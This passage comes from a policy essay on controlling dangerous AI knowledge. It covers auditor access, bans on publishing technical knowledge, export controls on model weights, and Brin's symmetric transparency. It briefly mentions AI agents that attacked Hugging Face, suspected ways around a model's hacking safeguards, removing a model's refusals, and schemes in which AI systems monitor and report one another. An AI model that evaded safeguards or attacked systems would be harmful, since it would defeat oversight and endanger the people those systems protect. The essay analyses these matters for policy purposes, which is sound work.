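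A right to publish also helps, especially if it includes the right to say what the auditor couldn't see. Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But if OpenAI refuses to confirm, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, so readers know where the report is weak. A right to publish wouldn't expose a fault that Apollo never heard about, so it also matters who can speak to the auditors.

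Employees often know where to look, so a third reply is to protect those who speak up. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI fired three employees. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI says they broke its rules on sensitive information and disputes Balesni's account. Balesni says his former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

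SB 53 protects employees whose job is to deal with the risk of critical safety incidents. If they have good reason to think their company is creating a catastrophic danger or breaking the law, they can report it to California's attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the authority to act. The protection doesn't cover reports to outside evaluators. Legislators could extend it to approved evaluators, and require them to keep genuine trade secrets private, so that employees could tell them where to look without risking their jobs.

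## Government bans on publishing technical knowledge

Outside inspectors can examine a model and keep its details private, but the company still decides whether to publish the weights. A government can remove that choice by making publication illegal. Governments have tried such bans, or something close to them, for knowledge about nuclear weapons, viruses and encryption, and are now considering them for AI.

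### What a ban needs

A ban can keep technical knowledge from spreading if five conditions hold:

1. Officials can identify the dangerous part and describe it in a rule.
2. Few people have it.
3. Others can't easily discover it for themselves.
4. Publishers in other countries cooperate.
5. The law lets the government stop publication.

A ban also stops useful work if officials can't separate dangerous knowledge from the rest. It only delays the spread of knowledge that many people already have or could rediscover, or that someone abroad publishes. A delay can be worthwhile when defenders use the time, but it is a much smaller benefit than lasting secrecy, and the ban does just as much harm.

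### Secret from the moment of creation

American officials normally make information secret by classifying a document. But under the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954, information about how to design, make or use nuclear weapons, produce the material for them, or get energy from that material is secret until the government declassifies it. The government reads the law as covering even an idea someone works out at home without seeing a secret document. Lawyers call such information *born secret*.

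In 1979 a small political magazine, *The Progressive*, tested the rule by planning to print an article on how the main parts of a hydrogen bomb fit together. The journalist Howard Morland had worked this out from published material and interviews, without a security clearance. He wanted to show that secrecy did more to keep citizens out of the debate about nuclear weapons than to keep other countries from building them. The government saw a draft and asked a federal judge in Wisconsin to block publication.

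This was a request for a *prior restraint*, an order that blocks publication instead of punishing it afterwards. American courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

Judge Robert Warren granted the order anyway. He accepted that the article wasn't a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might help a country build a hydrogen bomb sooner. He reasoned that wrongly blocking the article would take away some of the magazine's freedom, but wrongly allowing it could lead to a nuclear war that left nobody with any rights.

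People who want to withhold powerful AI models make a similar argument when they point out that nobody can recall a released model. The argument's weakness is that it leaves out how likely the disaster is, so a judge could use it to ban almost anything with a conceivable link to nuclear war.

The ban lasted about six months. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, put much of the same information in a letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. A Madison newspaper printed the letter on 16 September 1979. The government dropped its case the next day, and *The Progressive* ran Morland's article in November. No higher court decided whether the born-secret rule is constitutional.

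The government was trying to restrict a clearly defined subject under an unusually strong law, but too many people already had the knowledge or could work it out. Five countries had already built hydrogen bombs. During the case, a researcher for the magazine's side found a report with weapon details on the open shelves of the Los Alamos laboratory library.

Even so, hydrogen bombs did not spread quickly after the article appeared, probably because preventing proliferation never depended on secrecy alone. A bomb also requires uranium or plutonium, which governments can guard and count far more easily than ideas.

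### Two papers about bird flu

By 2011, the H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. That year, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin reported versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The teams wanted to know whether such a virus could arise in nature and which mutations health officials should watch for. The US government had helped pay for both studies.

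The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, whether *Science* and *Nature* should publish two papers on H5N1 bird flu, one by Ron Fouchier's group and one by Yoshihiro Kawaoka's. In December 2011 the board recommended publishing the general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work. In March 2012, after reading revised versions, it supported full publication of Kawaoka's paper unanimously and of Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Both papers appeared within three months.

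Part of the reason was new information. The ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air had not died of it, which many people had not understood from the first draft. The board also gave more weight to the benefits for countries watching for outbreaks.

But redaction was also hard to carry out, because health officials and vaccine researchers around the world needed the missing details, and nobody had a workable system for deciding who should receive them or for keeping them from everyone else. In this case officials could identify the dangerous part quite precisely, down to the list of mutations, but that list was also what the people working on defenses needed most.

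The other conditions were weak too. Fouchier had already described his results at a conference, and other virologists knew the techniques. The American board could only advise, and Fouchier worked in the Netherlands. The Dutch government made him apply for an export licence before he sent his revised paper to *Science*. He applied under protest, and the government granted the licence.

Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, argue that American regulations meant to prevent bioweapons may be increasing the risk of them. By August 2025, four leading AI companies had disclosed that their best models often exceeded human experts' knowledge of biology. People who test whether a model reveals dangerous information have to handle that information, so needing a licence to show it to a foreign colleague may make the test slower or worse.

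### A cipher that needed a licence

In the 1990s the United States controlled exports of encryption software as if it were a weapon. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and asked the State Department for permission to share the code and an academic paper describing it. The department refused permission for both.

Bernstein sued and won in a federal district court. As Alan Rozenshtein recounts in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, the court held that the paper was speech, and so was the source code, because it was written in a language people can read. Requiring a licence to export either was therefore an unconstitutional prior restraint. A panel of appeal judges agreed in 1999, but the appeals court withdrew that opinion so that more judges could rehear the case. The government loosened its rules before the rehearing,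 so *Bernstein*, like the *Progressive* case, ended without a final ruling from a higher court.

The controls were already failing by then. Cryptographers in many countries could write strong encryption. The makers of PGP, a popular encryption program, exported its source code in printed books, which the rules didn't cover, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages to rebuild the program.

Nobody could do that with a large AI model. At 3,000 characters a page, a 300-gigabyte weights file would fill about 100 million pages, and a person who read them all would learn nothing. This difference matters a lot to the legal argument over weights.

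### Whether weights are speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) finds it unclear whether weights count as speech, but thinks any scheme for licensing them should include First Amendment protections anyway.

A court could treat a restriction on weights in three ways:

- If weights aren't speech, the government needs little more than a sensible reason for the rule.
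- If weights are speech but the rule is aimed at what they do, the rule has to serve an important purpose without restricting much more speech than necessary.
- If the rule is aimed at what weights express, the government needs a compelling reason and has to choose the least restrictive method that works. Most laws fail this test, which lawyers call *strict scrutiny*.

An article in Lawfare argues for strict scrutiny on the grounds that language models are models of expressive activity and therefore a kind of "pure speech". It concedes that this is contestable and says lawmakers can still regulate AI systems if they are careful about what they regulate.

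Rozenshtein takes the opposite view, arguing that source code lets programmers explain ideas to each other, whereas weights are instructions for a machine. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that a safety law restricts weights because of the abilities they provide, not because of any message. The article discusses a bill that would stop a developer from passing on a model's weights only if the developer can't certify that nobody could reasonably expect the model to help cause mass casualties or similar harm.

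Courts have upheld restrictions of this kind on source code. In 2001, a federal appeals court upheld an order against a website that had posted a program for unlocking DVDs. The court accepted that the program was speech but found that the order targeted what the program did.

A February 2026 ruling also makes it harder to claim that all code is fully protected speech. Defense Distributed, which publishes designs for 3D-printed guns, had challenged New Jersey's limits on sharing them. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026), the appeals court said that code can be protected speech but that the company hadn't shown its own code was expressive. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the website LessWrong, therefore overstates how consistently courts treat computer code as protected speech.

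The argument that weights are mostly machinery seems stronger, at least for a rule based on hacking or biology tests. It would be much weaker if officials refused a licence because a model criticised the government. A research paper is plainly speech, so even if the government could block the weights of a dangerous model, it would have far more trouble blocking a short paper that explains how to remove a model's refusals.

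### What a licensing scheme would have to include

The Supreme Court set out safeguards for licensing speech in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. It ruled that the board must quickly either approve a film or go to court to block it, that the board must prove the film is unprotected, and that the court must rule promptly. In other cases, it has required clear standards, so that officials can't refuse a licence just because they dislike the speech.

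For model weights, the first safeguard would be a published test that a developer could run before applying, such as whether the model reaches a set level of hacking ability. A ban on models that "threaten national security" would be too vague.

The regulator would then need a short deadline. Open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by only a few months, so a model under review for a year could be obsolete before anybody decided whether it was dangerous. If the regulator refused permission, it would have to explain why to a judge, who would need a way to examine dangerous test results without making them public.

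Some of these safeguards will have been unnecessary if a court later decides that weights aren't speech. But they would burden the government fairly little, and without them a court that decided weights are speech could strike down the whole scheme.

Under American law, the government can punish harmful speech afterwards much more easily than it can block it beforehand, but punishing a developer doesn't bring back copies of a model that people have already downloaded. To overcome the presumption against prior restraint, the government would need good evidence that a particular model is dangerous, and much of the existing evidence on marginal risk is too weak for that.

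### Controlling weights as exports

Governments have so far approached AI models mainly through export law, which covers transfers to foreign countries and, in the United States, to foreigners inside the country. Four recent measures differ in what they restrict:

| Measure | What it restricts | What it leaves alone | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US rule, January 2025 | Exporting the weights of the most powerful closed models | Published weights | Formally rescinded in November 2026 |
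| US directive, June 2026 | Foreigners' access to two Anthropic models | All other models | Lifted by early July |
| China's draft, October 2026 | Exporting the weights and code of leading models | Technology already public, and use through an API or website | Draft, with registration required meanwhile |
| US rule, November 2026 | Chips in data centres that serve Chinese companies | Weights | In force since 19 November |

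The January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule applied to closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A company would have needed a licence to send such a model to even one firm in many countries, but could have posted the same file online for everyone without one. Export law has long exempted published information, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also judged that the benefits of open weights "currently outweigh the risks", in a notice that *The Open Weight Paradox* quotes.

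BIS told its staff in May 2025 not to enforce the rule. On 12 June 2026 it instead told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Lawfare reports that the bureau feared someone might have found a way around the models' safeguards against hacking. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. The government had lifted the controls by 9 July, according to *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank FDD.

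The directive did stop access at once, which would have been impossible with published weights. But it also cut off every American customer, and a competitor benefited. The next day Z.ai released GLM-5.2, advertising it as a model that any business could download and run regardless of borders. Z.ai had obviously trained the model beforehand, so the directive didn't cause the release, but it gave the company a very good selling point.

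### Where controls can still work

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but only if applied at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights.

A chokepoint is a stage where a few companies handle something that everyone else needs. Published weights have no chokepoint, since anyone who downloads them can share copies. Before publication, a regulator has only one developer to deal with. Before that, the developer has to get chips, which are the closest equivalent to uranium in AI because they are physical objects from a small number of suppliers.

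The November 2026 rule focuses on chips, requiring a licence for advanced chips going to a data centre anywhere that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of total processing performance, the government's measure of a chip's power. That is roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. The rule can also apply to chips already in a data centre if the centre starts renting them to such a company.

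A rule that limits a developer's computing power will probably make it take longer to train a dangerous model, but has no effect on models the developer has already trained. The rule also targets dangerous models poorly, because it affects harmless ones just as much.

The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. BIS had advised that renting out computing power wasn't an export, because the customer receives no chips or software. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), an analysis by the law firm WilmerHale, notes that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. Congress had not passed the bill when the analysis appeared in mid-November. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before its term ends on 3 January 2027. Because the bill concerns computing power, it wouldn't stop anyone from publishing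 weights.

Besides sanctions on Chinese labs, the Trump administration has considered putting Moonshot on a trade blacklist and making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models, according to Lawfare. Neither measure would remove the copies of the models that people already have.

### China's position

The effectiveness of any ban on open weights now depends heavily on China, whose companies publish most of the leading open-weight models. An American ban would leave those models online. It would make a difference only if an American company wanted to release the weights of a better model, and the companies with the best models don't want to do that.

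The Chinese government could stop Chinese companies from publishing their models. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) infers that because officials allowed the releases of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, they did not see either model as an unacceptable risk. He doubts that fear of dissidents will change their minds, because the state already monitors the internet closely, but he thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests might.

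China also has reasons to keep publishing. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes open weights as a way to make up for a shortage of computing power and to give Chinese chipmakers a model to design for. Cheung and Wang expected the government to settle on three levels: basic models that anyone can release, frontier models that need a security review, and the most sensitive models, which stay in China.

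On 16 October 2026, the government proposed adding 40 technologies to its export-control list, 23 of them related to AI. Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, explains that a frontier model would need a licence if it meets any one of three tests:

- it has at least two trillion weights;
- its developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it;
- it ranks in the top ten of a Chinese or international leaderboard.

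The draft would go further and ban companies from exporting any AI that is very good at writing and running malicious code, escaping from test environments or copying itself, unless the system was already public.

China's commerce ministry said it wanted to prevent attacks on infrastructure and government systems, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). It also promised simple procedures for open-source exports, such as automatic licences. Colville mainly asks whether these will only add paperwork or become a new way to control what companies release.

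The answer depends partly on what counts as an export. While the draft is pending, companies have to register certain transfers, such as selling a technology abroad or licensing it to a foreign company. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) calls this interim registration unprecedented and suggests that the ministry is still deciding how to define the export of a model. A system designed for deals between two companies is hard to apply to weights posted online that anyone can download.

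The three criteria for frontier models are also poor measures of danger. They are easy to check, which is useful in a rule, but a popular and harmless model could need a licence because of its ranking. The ban on dangerous hacking systems is better targeted, but somebody has to test models for those abilities before release. DeepSeek's voluntary release policy, published in December, already includes such tests.

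Shivam reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that China's draft export controls do not cover access through APIs and websites. Foreign customers could therefore still use a restricted model. Comments on the draft closed on 15 November.

### What a national ban would miss

Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. A ban could apply to publishing, hosting or using the models, and enforcement gets harder in that order. A government can find the few companies able to train a leading model. It can order a large website to remove a model file, but people can still share the file directly. To stop people from using the file, the government would have to know what is on millions of private computers.

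A ban on publishing is therefore the most practical kind of ban, but it needs agreement among the countries where developers work. NTIA's *Policy Approaches*, from a US government report on open models, warns that if other capable countries don't restrict weights too, the risks will persist whatever the US does. It also notes that people make sexual abuse images with models far too small for a rule on frontier systems to cover. Just Security, a website on law and foreign policy, accepts that export controls may gain time but doubts that they can determine who leads in AI when so many people worldwide are building on open models.

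This is a strong objection to a lasting national ban, but a weaker one to a joint delay by the United States and China, because nearly all frontier developers are in those two countries. Their governments agreed in September 2026 to hold talks on AI, though a shared rule on weights would require much more than an agreement to talk.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects mainly because it considers restrictions on open models a greater danger to innovation and liberty than the models currently are to security. Open models are often cheaper and easier to adapt, and without them a government could more easily interfere with people's access to information. The July industry letter that Nvidia signed makes a similar argument from history, noting that open-source software now supports most of the internet and that even the American military uses it.

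Most open-source software, however, can't help a novice break into hundreds of networks, and its publishers don't depend on safeguards that users can remove. Cato doesn't address this difference, so its argument is more convincing against a ban on all open models than against a rule for the few that fail a serious test. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* takes a middle position, calling a ban a terrible idea but arguing that open models should have to meet the same requirements to reduce risk as closed ones.

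### Countries that rely on other people's models

For most of the world, the dispute is also about national sovereignty. A country that uses AI through an American company's servers can lose access overnight, as Anthropic's foreign customers did in June 2026, while a country with its own copy of the weights can keep using them whatever the American or Chinese government decides. Two days after the directive, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published an open model built on Alibaba's Qwen.

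Published model weights cannot be recalled. This makes them dangerous if criminals use them, but also valuable to governments that fear being cut off from AI models. After publication, no rule can remove the danger without also removing the benefit. A licensing scheme could give trusted governments copies of a restricted model, but the licensing country would still choose whom to trust, and many governments would see that as the problem.

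Open weights don't make a country fully independent, though, because it still needs chips to run the model and someone else to train the next one. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, an October 2026 CNAS analysis of the implications for sovereignty, describes China's draft controls as a possible shift away from its long support for open models. If China stops publishing its best work, Rio could keep running the model it has, but that model would fall further behind each year.

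## Symmetric transparency between the watchers and the watched

Under any ban on publishing, the officials who license a model still see its test results, and the company that built it still sees everything. David Brin, a physicist and science fiction writer, thinks societies should worry less about who is watching and more about whether everyone else can watch back. His book *The Transparent Society* (1998) is mostly about cameras and databases, but its argument applies to any powerful group that knows more about other people than they know about it. *Symmetric transparency* means that people can watch those who watch them, and just as closely.

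### Two cities full of cameras

Brin, in *The Challenge of an Open Society*, the first chapter of the book, imagines two cities with a camera on every lamp post and hardly any street crime. In one, the pictures go only to the police. In the other, anyone can call up any camera, including those in police headquarters and in the room where officers watch the screens. Homes in the second city stay private. Brin finds neither city very appealing, but he thinks everyone would choose the second. His argument goes like this:

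1. Surveillance tools will spread whatever the law says, because they keep getting smaller and cheaper.
2. The rich, the police and governments will have them with or without permission, so laws against looking mostly blind everyone else.
3. Powerful people do the most damage when nobody can see and criticise what they are doing.
4. So the remedy is to let everyone look, especially at those in power.

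Brin's prediction about cameras has held up well. In 1998 he was impressed that a disguised camera cost only $399, and most people now carry a better one in their phones.

Amsterdam's welfare model fits his point about who loses access to information. Privacy law kept applicants' records from journalists, but not from the city investigating those applicants.

Brin goes too far, though, when he says that laws never keep the powerful from looking. In *On Surveillance and Privacy*, Brin (2010) writes that he has challenged people for a decade to name a time when such laws worked for long, and that nobody has. The secret ballot seems to be a good example. Many governments would like to know how each citizen voted, but in some democracies they have been unable to find out for more than a century, because ballot papers carry no names and there is no record to look up. This secrecy also protects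 the weak, since voters who can't prove how they voted are hard to bribe or threaten.

Brin makes the point more carefully in *Omniveillance and Ubiquitous Law Enforcement* (2015), where he argues that a privacy law restrains powerful people only if they are already accountable enough to obey it. He wants information to open up evenly, so that nobody gains an unfair advantage along the way, and he doesn't think openness is always better than secrecy.

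Brin thinks openness can protect privacy. People in restaurants rarely stare at other tables, partly because someone would notice. If the owner put paper screens between the tables, a snoop could poke a hole in one and watch undisturbed. This is a good point about diners, who can all embarrass each other about equally, but it is less clear that it applies when one side has more power, as a police officer does over a diner.

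### Watching from below

In *Sousveillance*, Mann, Nolan and Wellman (2003) gave that name to the kind of watching Brin wants more of, in which people watch those in authority over them. The word comes from the French for "below" and "watch". Their term for equals watching each other is *coveillance*.

In 2001 Mann and his students tried sousveillance by wearing cameras into shops that had their own cameras. Staff objected most in places with the most surveillance, such as casinos and jewellers. They objected less if the wearer seemed to be taking orders from a boss over a headset. The visits were performances rather than controlled experiments, but they suggest that staff cared more about who had authorised the camera than about the camera itself.

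The best-known example in the paper is George Holliday's video of Los Angeles police officers beating Rodney King in 1991. It led to a state trial of four officers, but the jury convicted none of them. A federal jury convicted two of them a year later. Millions of people had seen the tape, but only prosecutors and juries could act against the officers. Mann and colleagues concede that if everyone watches everyone, this may only serve whoever already has power.

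Brin's 2015 article cites an early study in which police body cameras reduced unacceptable use of force, but a later randomised trial with more than 2,000 officers in Washington, D.C., found no detectable effect. Body cameras are a poor test of sousveillance, because the police department usually keeps the footage.

### Schneier's objection

The security expert Bruce Schneier (2008), in *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"*, argues that mutual disclosure keeps power balanced only between people who were already equally powerful. A police officer who sees your identification can look you up in databases, open a file on you or put you on a watch list, but you gain no comparable power from seeing the officer's.

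Schneier suggests thinking of a person's power as an exponent on the value of new information. Taken literally, this means that equal disclosure can increase the more powerful person's advantage. If a citizen with an exponent of 1 and an official with an exponent of 2 each give the other 10 units of information, the citizen gains 10 and the official gains 10², or 100.

He concludes that forcing openness on governments is generally good and forcing it on ordinary people is generally bad. His example is Erik Crespo, a 17-year-old arrested by New York police over a shooting. A detective swore that he had never questioned Crespo, but Crespo had secretly recorded the questioning on an MP3 player. Prosecutors then offered Crespo seven years instead of fifteen, and the detective faced perjury charges.

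### Brin's reply

Brin's reply, *In Defense of a Transparent Society*, argues that Schneier's point about power applies equally to secrets. More powerful people can do more with what they hide, so a society full of secrets also favours the strong.

This is right, but it mainly supports requiring the powerful to be open, which Schneier already wants. He and Brin disagree about whether ordinary people have to be open too. Brin objects that if only elites have to be open, someone must decide who counts as one, and elites will write the definition and exploit the exceptions.

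AI law gives some reason to think this problem is manageable. California's SB 53 places its main duties on developers that exceed set thresholds for computing and revenue, so outsiders can roughly check which companies count as powerful. Companies can lobby over where the thresholds are set, but that is a smaller problem than having no way to set them.

Brin also argues that citizens can increase their power by acting together in campaign groups, and that they can benefit when elites fight each other, as when regulators take on corporations. He adds that when police arrest people for recording them, judges always dismiss the case. Even if that were true, those arrested would still have spent time under arrest.

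Readers also debated this in the comments on *Privacy and Power*, the copy of the essay on Schneier's blog. One defended Brin, arguing that in a fully open society you could see every database search the officer had run on you and report any abuse. Another replied that the officer and his friends could keep their list on paper. A third said that someone they knew had been beaten after asking to see an officer's badge.

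### When being seen costs nothing

Equal visibility deters people equally only if the consequences are equal too. Suppose a citizen and an official could each gain 10 from some abuse, and other people would notice it 90% of the time, but the citizen would face a penalty of 100 and the official a penalty of 5.

| Illustration | Chance that others notice | Penalty | Expected loss | Worth it for a gain of 10? |
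|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizen | 90% | 100 | 90 | No |
| Official | 90% | 5 | 4.5 | Yes |
| Official under constant watch | 100% | 5 | 5 | Yes |
| Official facing the citizen's penalty, but mostly hidden | 5% | 100 | 5 | Yes |

No number of cameras will deter the official while the penalty is 5. At 90% visibility, the penalty has to exceed 10 ÷ 0.9, or about 11, to deter him or her. Brin is right that visibility matters, because even a large penalty doesn't help much if nobody is looking.

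The two numbers aren't independent, however. Crespo's recording exposed the detective's lie and also put him at risk of punishment, because prosecutors could hardly ignore it. Brin relies on this effect when he talks about campaign groups and rival elites. It sometimes works, but it depends on existing courts, newspapers and voters.

AI companies have a similar advantage over their customers. A company that hosts a model can check its usage records for misuse and ban the customers responsible. SB 53 gives some visibility in return by making large developers publish their safety plans, but it caps fines at $1 million per violation. For a company with annual revenue above $500 million, that is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Bad publicity may cost the company more than the fine if customers care about the violation.

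### Everyone as a guard against a deadly virus

Brin proposes mutual transparency mainly as a defense against tyranny. *The Transparent Society*, a forum post that borrows his title, applies the same idea to dangerous technology. In its example, someone discovers how to make a species-ending virus with very common lab equipment, and every government fails to see the threat. If everyone could watch everyone, biotech workers could notice a colleague reading about the method, keeping copies of it, or going into the lab at three in the morning.

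Nick Bostrom has also considered surveillance for this purpose, a proposal covered in the section on monitoring the people who hold dangerous knowledge. The forum author adds that surveillance might be less likely to turn into tyranny if everybody had access to it, because the people running it would be just as visible as anyone else.

In *Transparent Society & Sousveillance*, a talk for the Foresight Institute, Brin argued that centrally controlled societies are bad at noticing their own mistakes, and that most errors are caught when people of similar standing check each other. He was discussing the view that, when technologies let a small group do enormous damage, only central control can catch such a group in time.

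This has some merit, since a colleague at the next bench probably knows better than a distant official what normal work looks like. But a commenter under the post pointed out that it takes only one person who escapes notice, and that people already have more information than they can pay attention to. Another asked how much it helps to watch the police when the police still have all the guns.

### Nosy neighbours

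Open surveillance could also make people conform. A reader of Schneier's blog gave the example of someone who is gay or an atheist in a strict religious community. That person and their neighbours might disclose the same kinds of facts about themselves, but only that person would suffer for it. Schneier's objection about the police therefore also applies to a majority of neighbours.

The forum author hopes that when everybody's oddities are on view, people will have to get used to them. Brin is less sure that this would happen by itself. In his talk, he accepted that a 51% majority could openly vote to suppress the other 49%. His answer was a culture that treats nosiness as the worst offence, so that anyone who complains about a neighbour gets into trouble instead of the neighbour.

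That would be a pleasant place to live, but it doesn't fit well with using colleagues as guards. The biotech workers have to be nosy enough to notice that somebody seems moody and ask what they were doing in the lab at night. A society could perhaps allow this in a few dangerous jobs and discourage it everywhere else, but then it would be monitoring particular people and no longer opening everything to everyone.

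### Stuck halfway

The forum author says the post is about whether a transparent society would be good, not how to get there, but several of the objections are about getting there. One commenter expects the change to stop halfway, with ordinary people's lives fully visible while those at the top keep their privacy on national security grounds. The commenter notes that police body cameras tend to fail at moments convenient for the police.

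The proposed remedy, if the change stalls, is to undo all of it. But the people who would have to undo it can now see everyone else without being seen.

In another, more worrying exchange, the commenter predicts that people would invent secret languages, and the author answers that obvious ones would be illegal. Somebody would then have to decide which conversations are too obscure and punish the speakers. An authority with that power seems unlikely to be much less dangerous than the one the cameras were supposed to keep in check.

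There is hardly any evidence about how people would behave under full transparency. The author knows of one small-scale attempt at it, which was inconclusive.

Another suggestion in the comments is to keep information private by default but let people prove selected facts about themselves, as an AI company can with a zero-knowledge proof. This avoids most of the problems with conformity, but it doesn't help with the virus, because someone making one won't volunteer the proof.

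### AI systems that report each other

Brin has since applied his idea to AI. In an essay for Wired, *Give Every AI a Soul*, he argues that people will soon be too slow to catch an AI system that cheats, so other AI systems will have to do it. The scheme works roughly like this:

1. Each advanced AI system gets its own identity, which Brin ties to a particular piece of computer hardware so that it is hard to fake.
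2. People, companies and other AI systems check this identity and refuse to deal with any system that doesn't have one.
3. A system that detects and reports another's bad behaviour gets a reward, such as more memory or processing power.
4. Because the systems are separate and about equally capable, each can keep up with the others as they all improve.

Brin (2026) still holds this view and calls this kind of competition the only method that ever tamed human predators. He writes in Wired, however, that he doesn't know whether the scheme will work.

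Brin's scheme depends on AI systems competing when they could cooperate. The agents that attacked Hugging Face cooperated, but they aren't a fair test of the scheme, because nearly all of them ran on one model and Brin wants separate individuals. Still, companies tend to run many copies of one model, since copying a good model is much cheaper than building hundreds of different ones.

AI systems may also be poor judges of each other, as METR's investigators found when they used an OpenAI model to read those agents' transcripts.

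Rewards could also produce too many reports. Suppose 10 of 1,000 AI systems are misbehaving, and the others correctly report 95% of those and wrongly report 5% of the rest. About 10 reports would be justified and 50 mistaken. Somebody would have to sort them, and Brin deliberately leaves open what the courts for AI systems would look like. People would again be too slow to do the sorting, and AI systems that did it would need oversight themselves.

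### Rivals who inspect each other

Competing companies could watch each other too. Anthropic's researchers would be good at finding faults in OpenAI's safety work and would have a strong incentive to report them. They would also learn OpenAI's methods, which could make the race between the two companies closer. And two companies that inspect each other every year may agree not to look too closely. An outside evaluator would have less to gain from the companies' secrets, but the arrangement would be symmetric only if the evaluator disclosed its own funding and methods.

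The forum author thinks openness could prevent wars between states, because a fully transparent country could prove that it wasn't planning an attack. But it would also be showing its defences to enemies who showed nothing in return. The author compares this to a chess game in which your opponent sees all your pieces and you see only some of theirs, and suggests war games to test whether a rich, open country could still win.

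A treaty avoids that problem by opening both sides at once. The best precedent is the Open Skies Treaty, which more than thirty countries in Europe and North America joined. President Eisenhower had proposed something similar in 1955, and the Soviet Union refused. Countries signed the treaty in 1992, and it took effect in 2002. It let them fly unarmed planes over each other's territory and take photographs, on terms that were carefully equal:

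- No country could make more flights over another than it had to accept in return.
- The host country could inspect the plane and put its own people on board.
- The cameras could show details down to about 30 centimetres, enough to tell a tank from a truck.
- Every member could get copies of the pictures, including countries with no spy satellites.

The United States left in 2020, accusing Russia of restricting flights over some areas, and Russia left the next year. Mutual inspection lasts only as long as each side thinks it is getting a fair return. The treaty let its members observe each other on equal terms, but it had no way to make a powerful member stay.

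An Open Skies treaty for AI would need more than aerial photographs. They can show a new data centre but not what its chips are computing, and a data centre training a dangerous model looks just like one serving a harmless chatbot. The United States and China would need inspectors inside the buildings, or records from the chips themselves, to check a promise not to train a certain kind of model.

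### What everyone would get to see

The hardest problem for symmetric transparency is that it could also spread dangerous knowledge. Open Skies limited camera detail, so its pictures showed where the tanks were but not how to build one. If the forum author's transparent society showed everything, anyone watching the researcher who had discovered the virus method could learn it too.

Suppose one person has the method and intends to use it, and open surveillance would stop such a person 90% of the time. The chance of disaster is then 10%. Now suppose the same openness reveals the method to everyone, and ten other people with the same intention take it up in place of the first. If each has an independent 10% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Surveillance would have to stop each of them 99% of the time to bring the risk back to about 10%.

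Anyone proposing symmetric transparency has to specify whether it would reveal people's conduct or their technical knowledge. Conduct includes who entered a laboratory, who ordered which materials, and how much computing power a company is using. Technical knowledge includes the genetic sequence of a virus and the weights of a model. Letting the public see an AI company's weights is the same as publishing them, so it carries all the risks of open weights.

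In practice, the two are hard to separate. A video of someone working at a lab bench records their conduct, but it could also teach a novice how to handle cells, and novices in the 2025 trial struggled with such practical work. Judging conduct also takes knowledge, since a neighbour who doesn't know what the dangerous method involves can't tell which chemical orders should worry them.

A workable version would probably give the details to a few trained people and make their conduct visible to everyone. The public could see in a log that an inspector opened a certain file at three in the morning, and ask why, without being able to open the file.

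## Monitoring the people who hold dangerous knowledge

An inspector can keep a file private only while few other people know what is in it. Once dangerous knowledge has spread, or many people could work it out, a government has nothing left to lock up. It could still watch the people able to use the knowledge. The case for doing that has four premises:

1. Some dangerous knowledge will spread whatever anyone does to contain it.
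2. A few people who have it could do enormous harm.
3. Either few enough people can use it for a government to watch them all, or watching everyone is affordable.
4. The watchers would stop most attempts in time, and would do less harm than they prevent.

### The black ball

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

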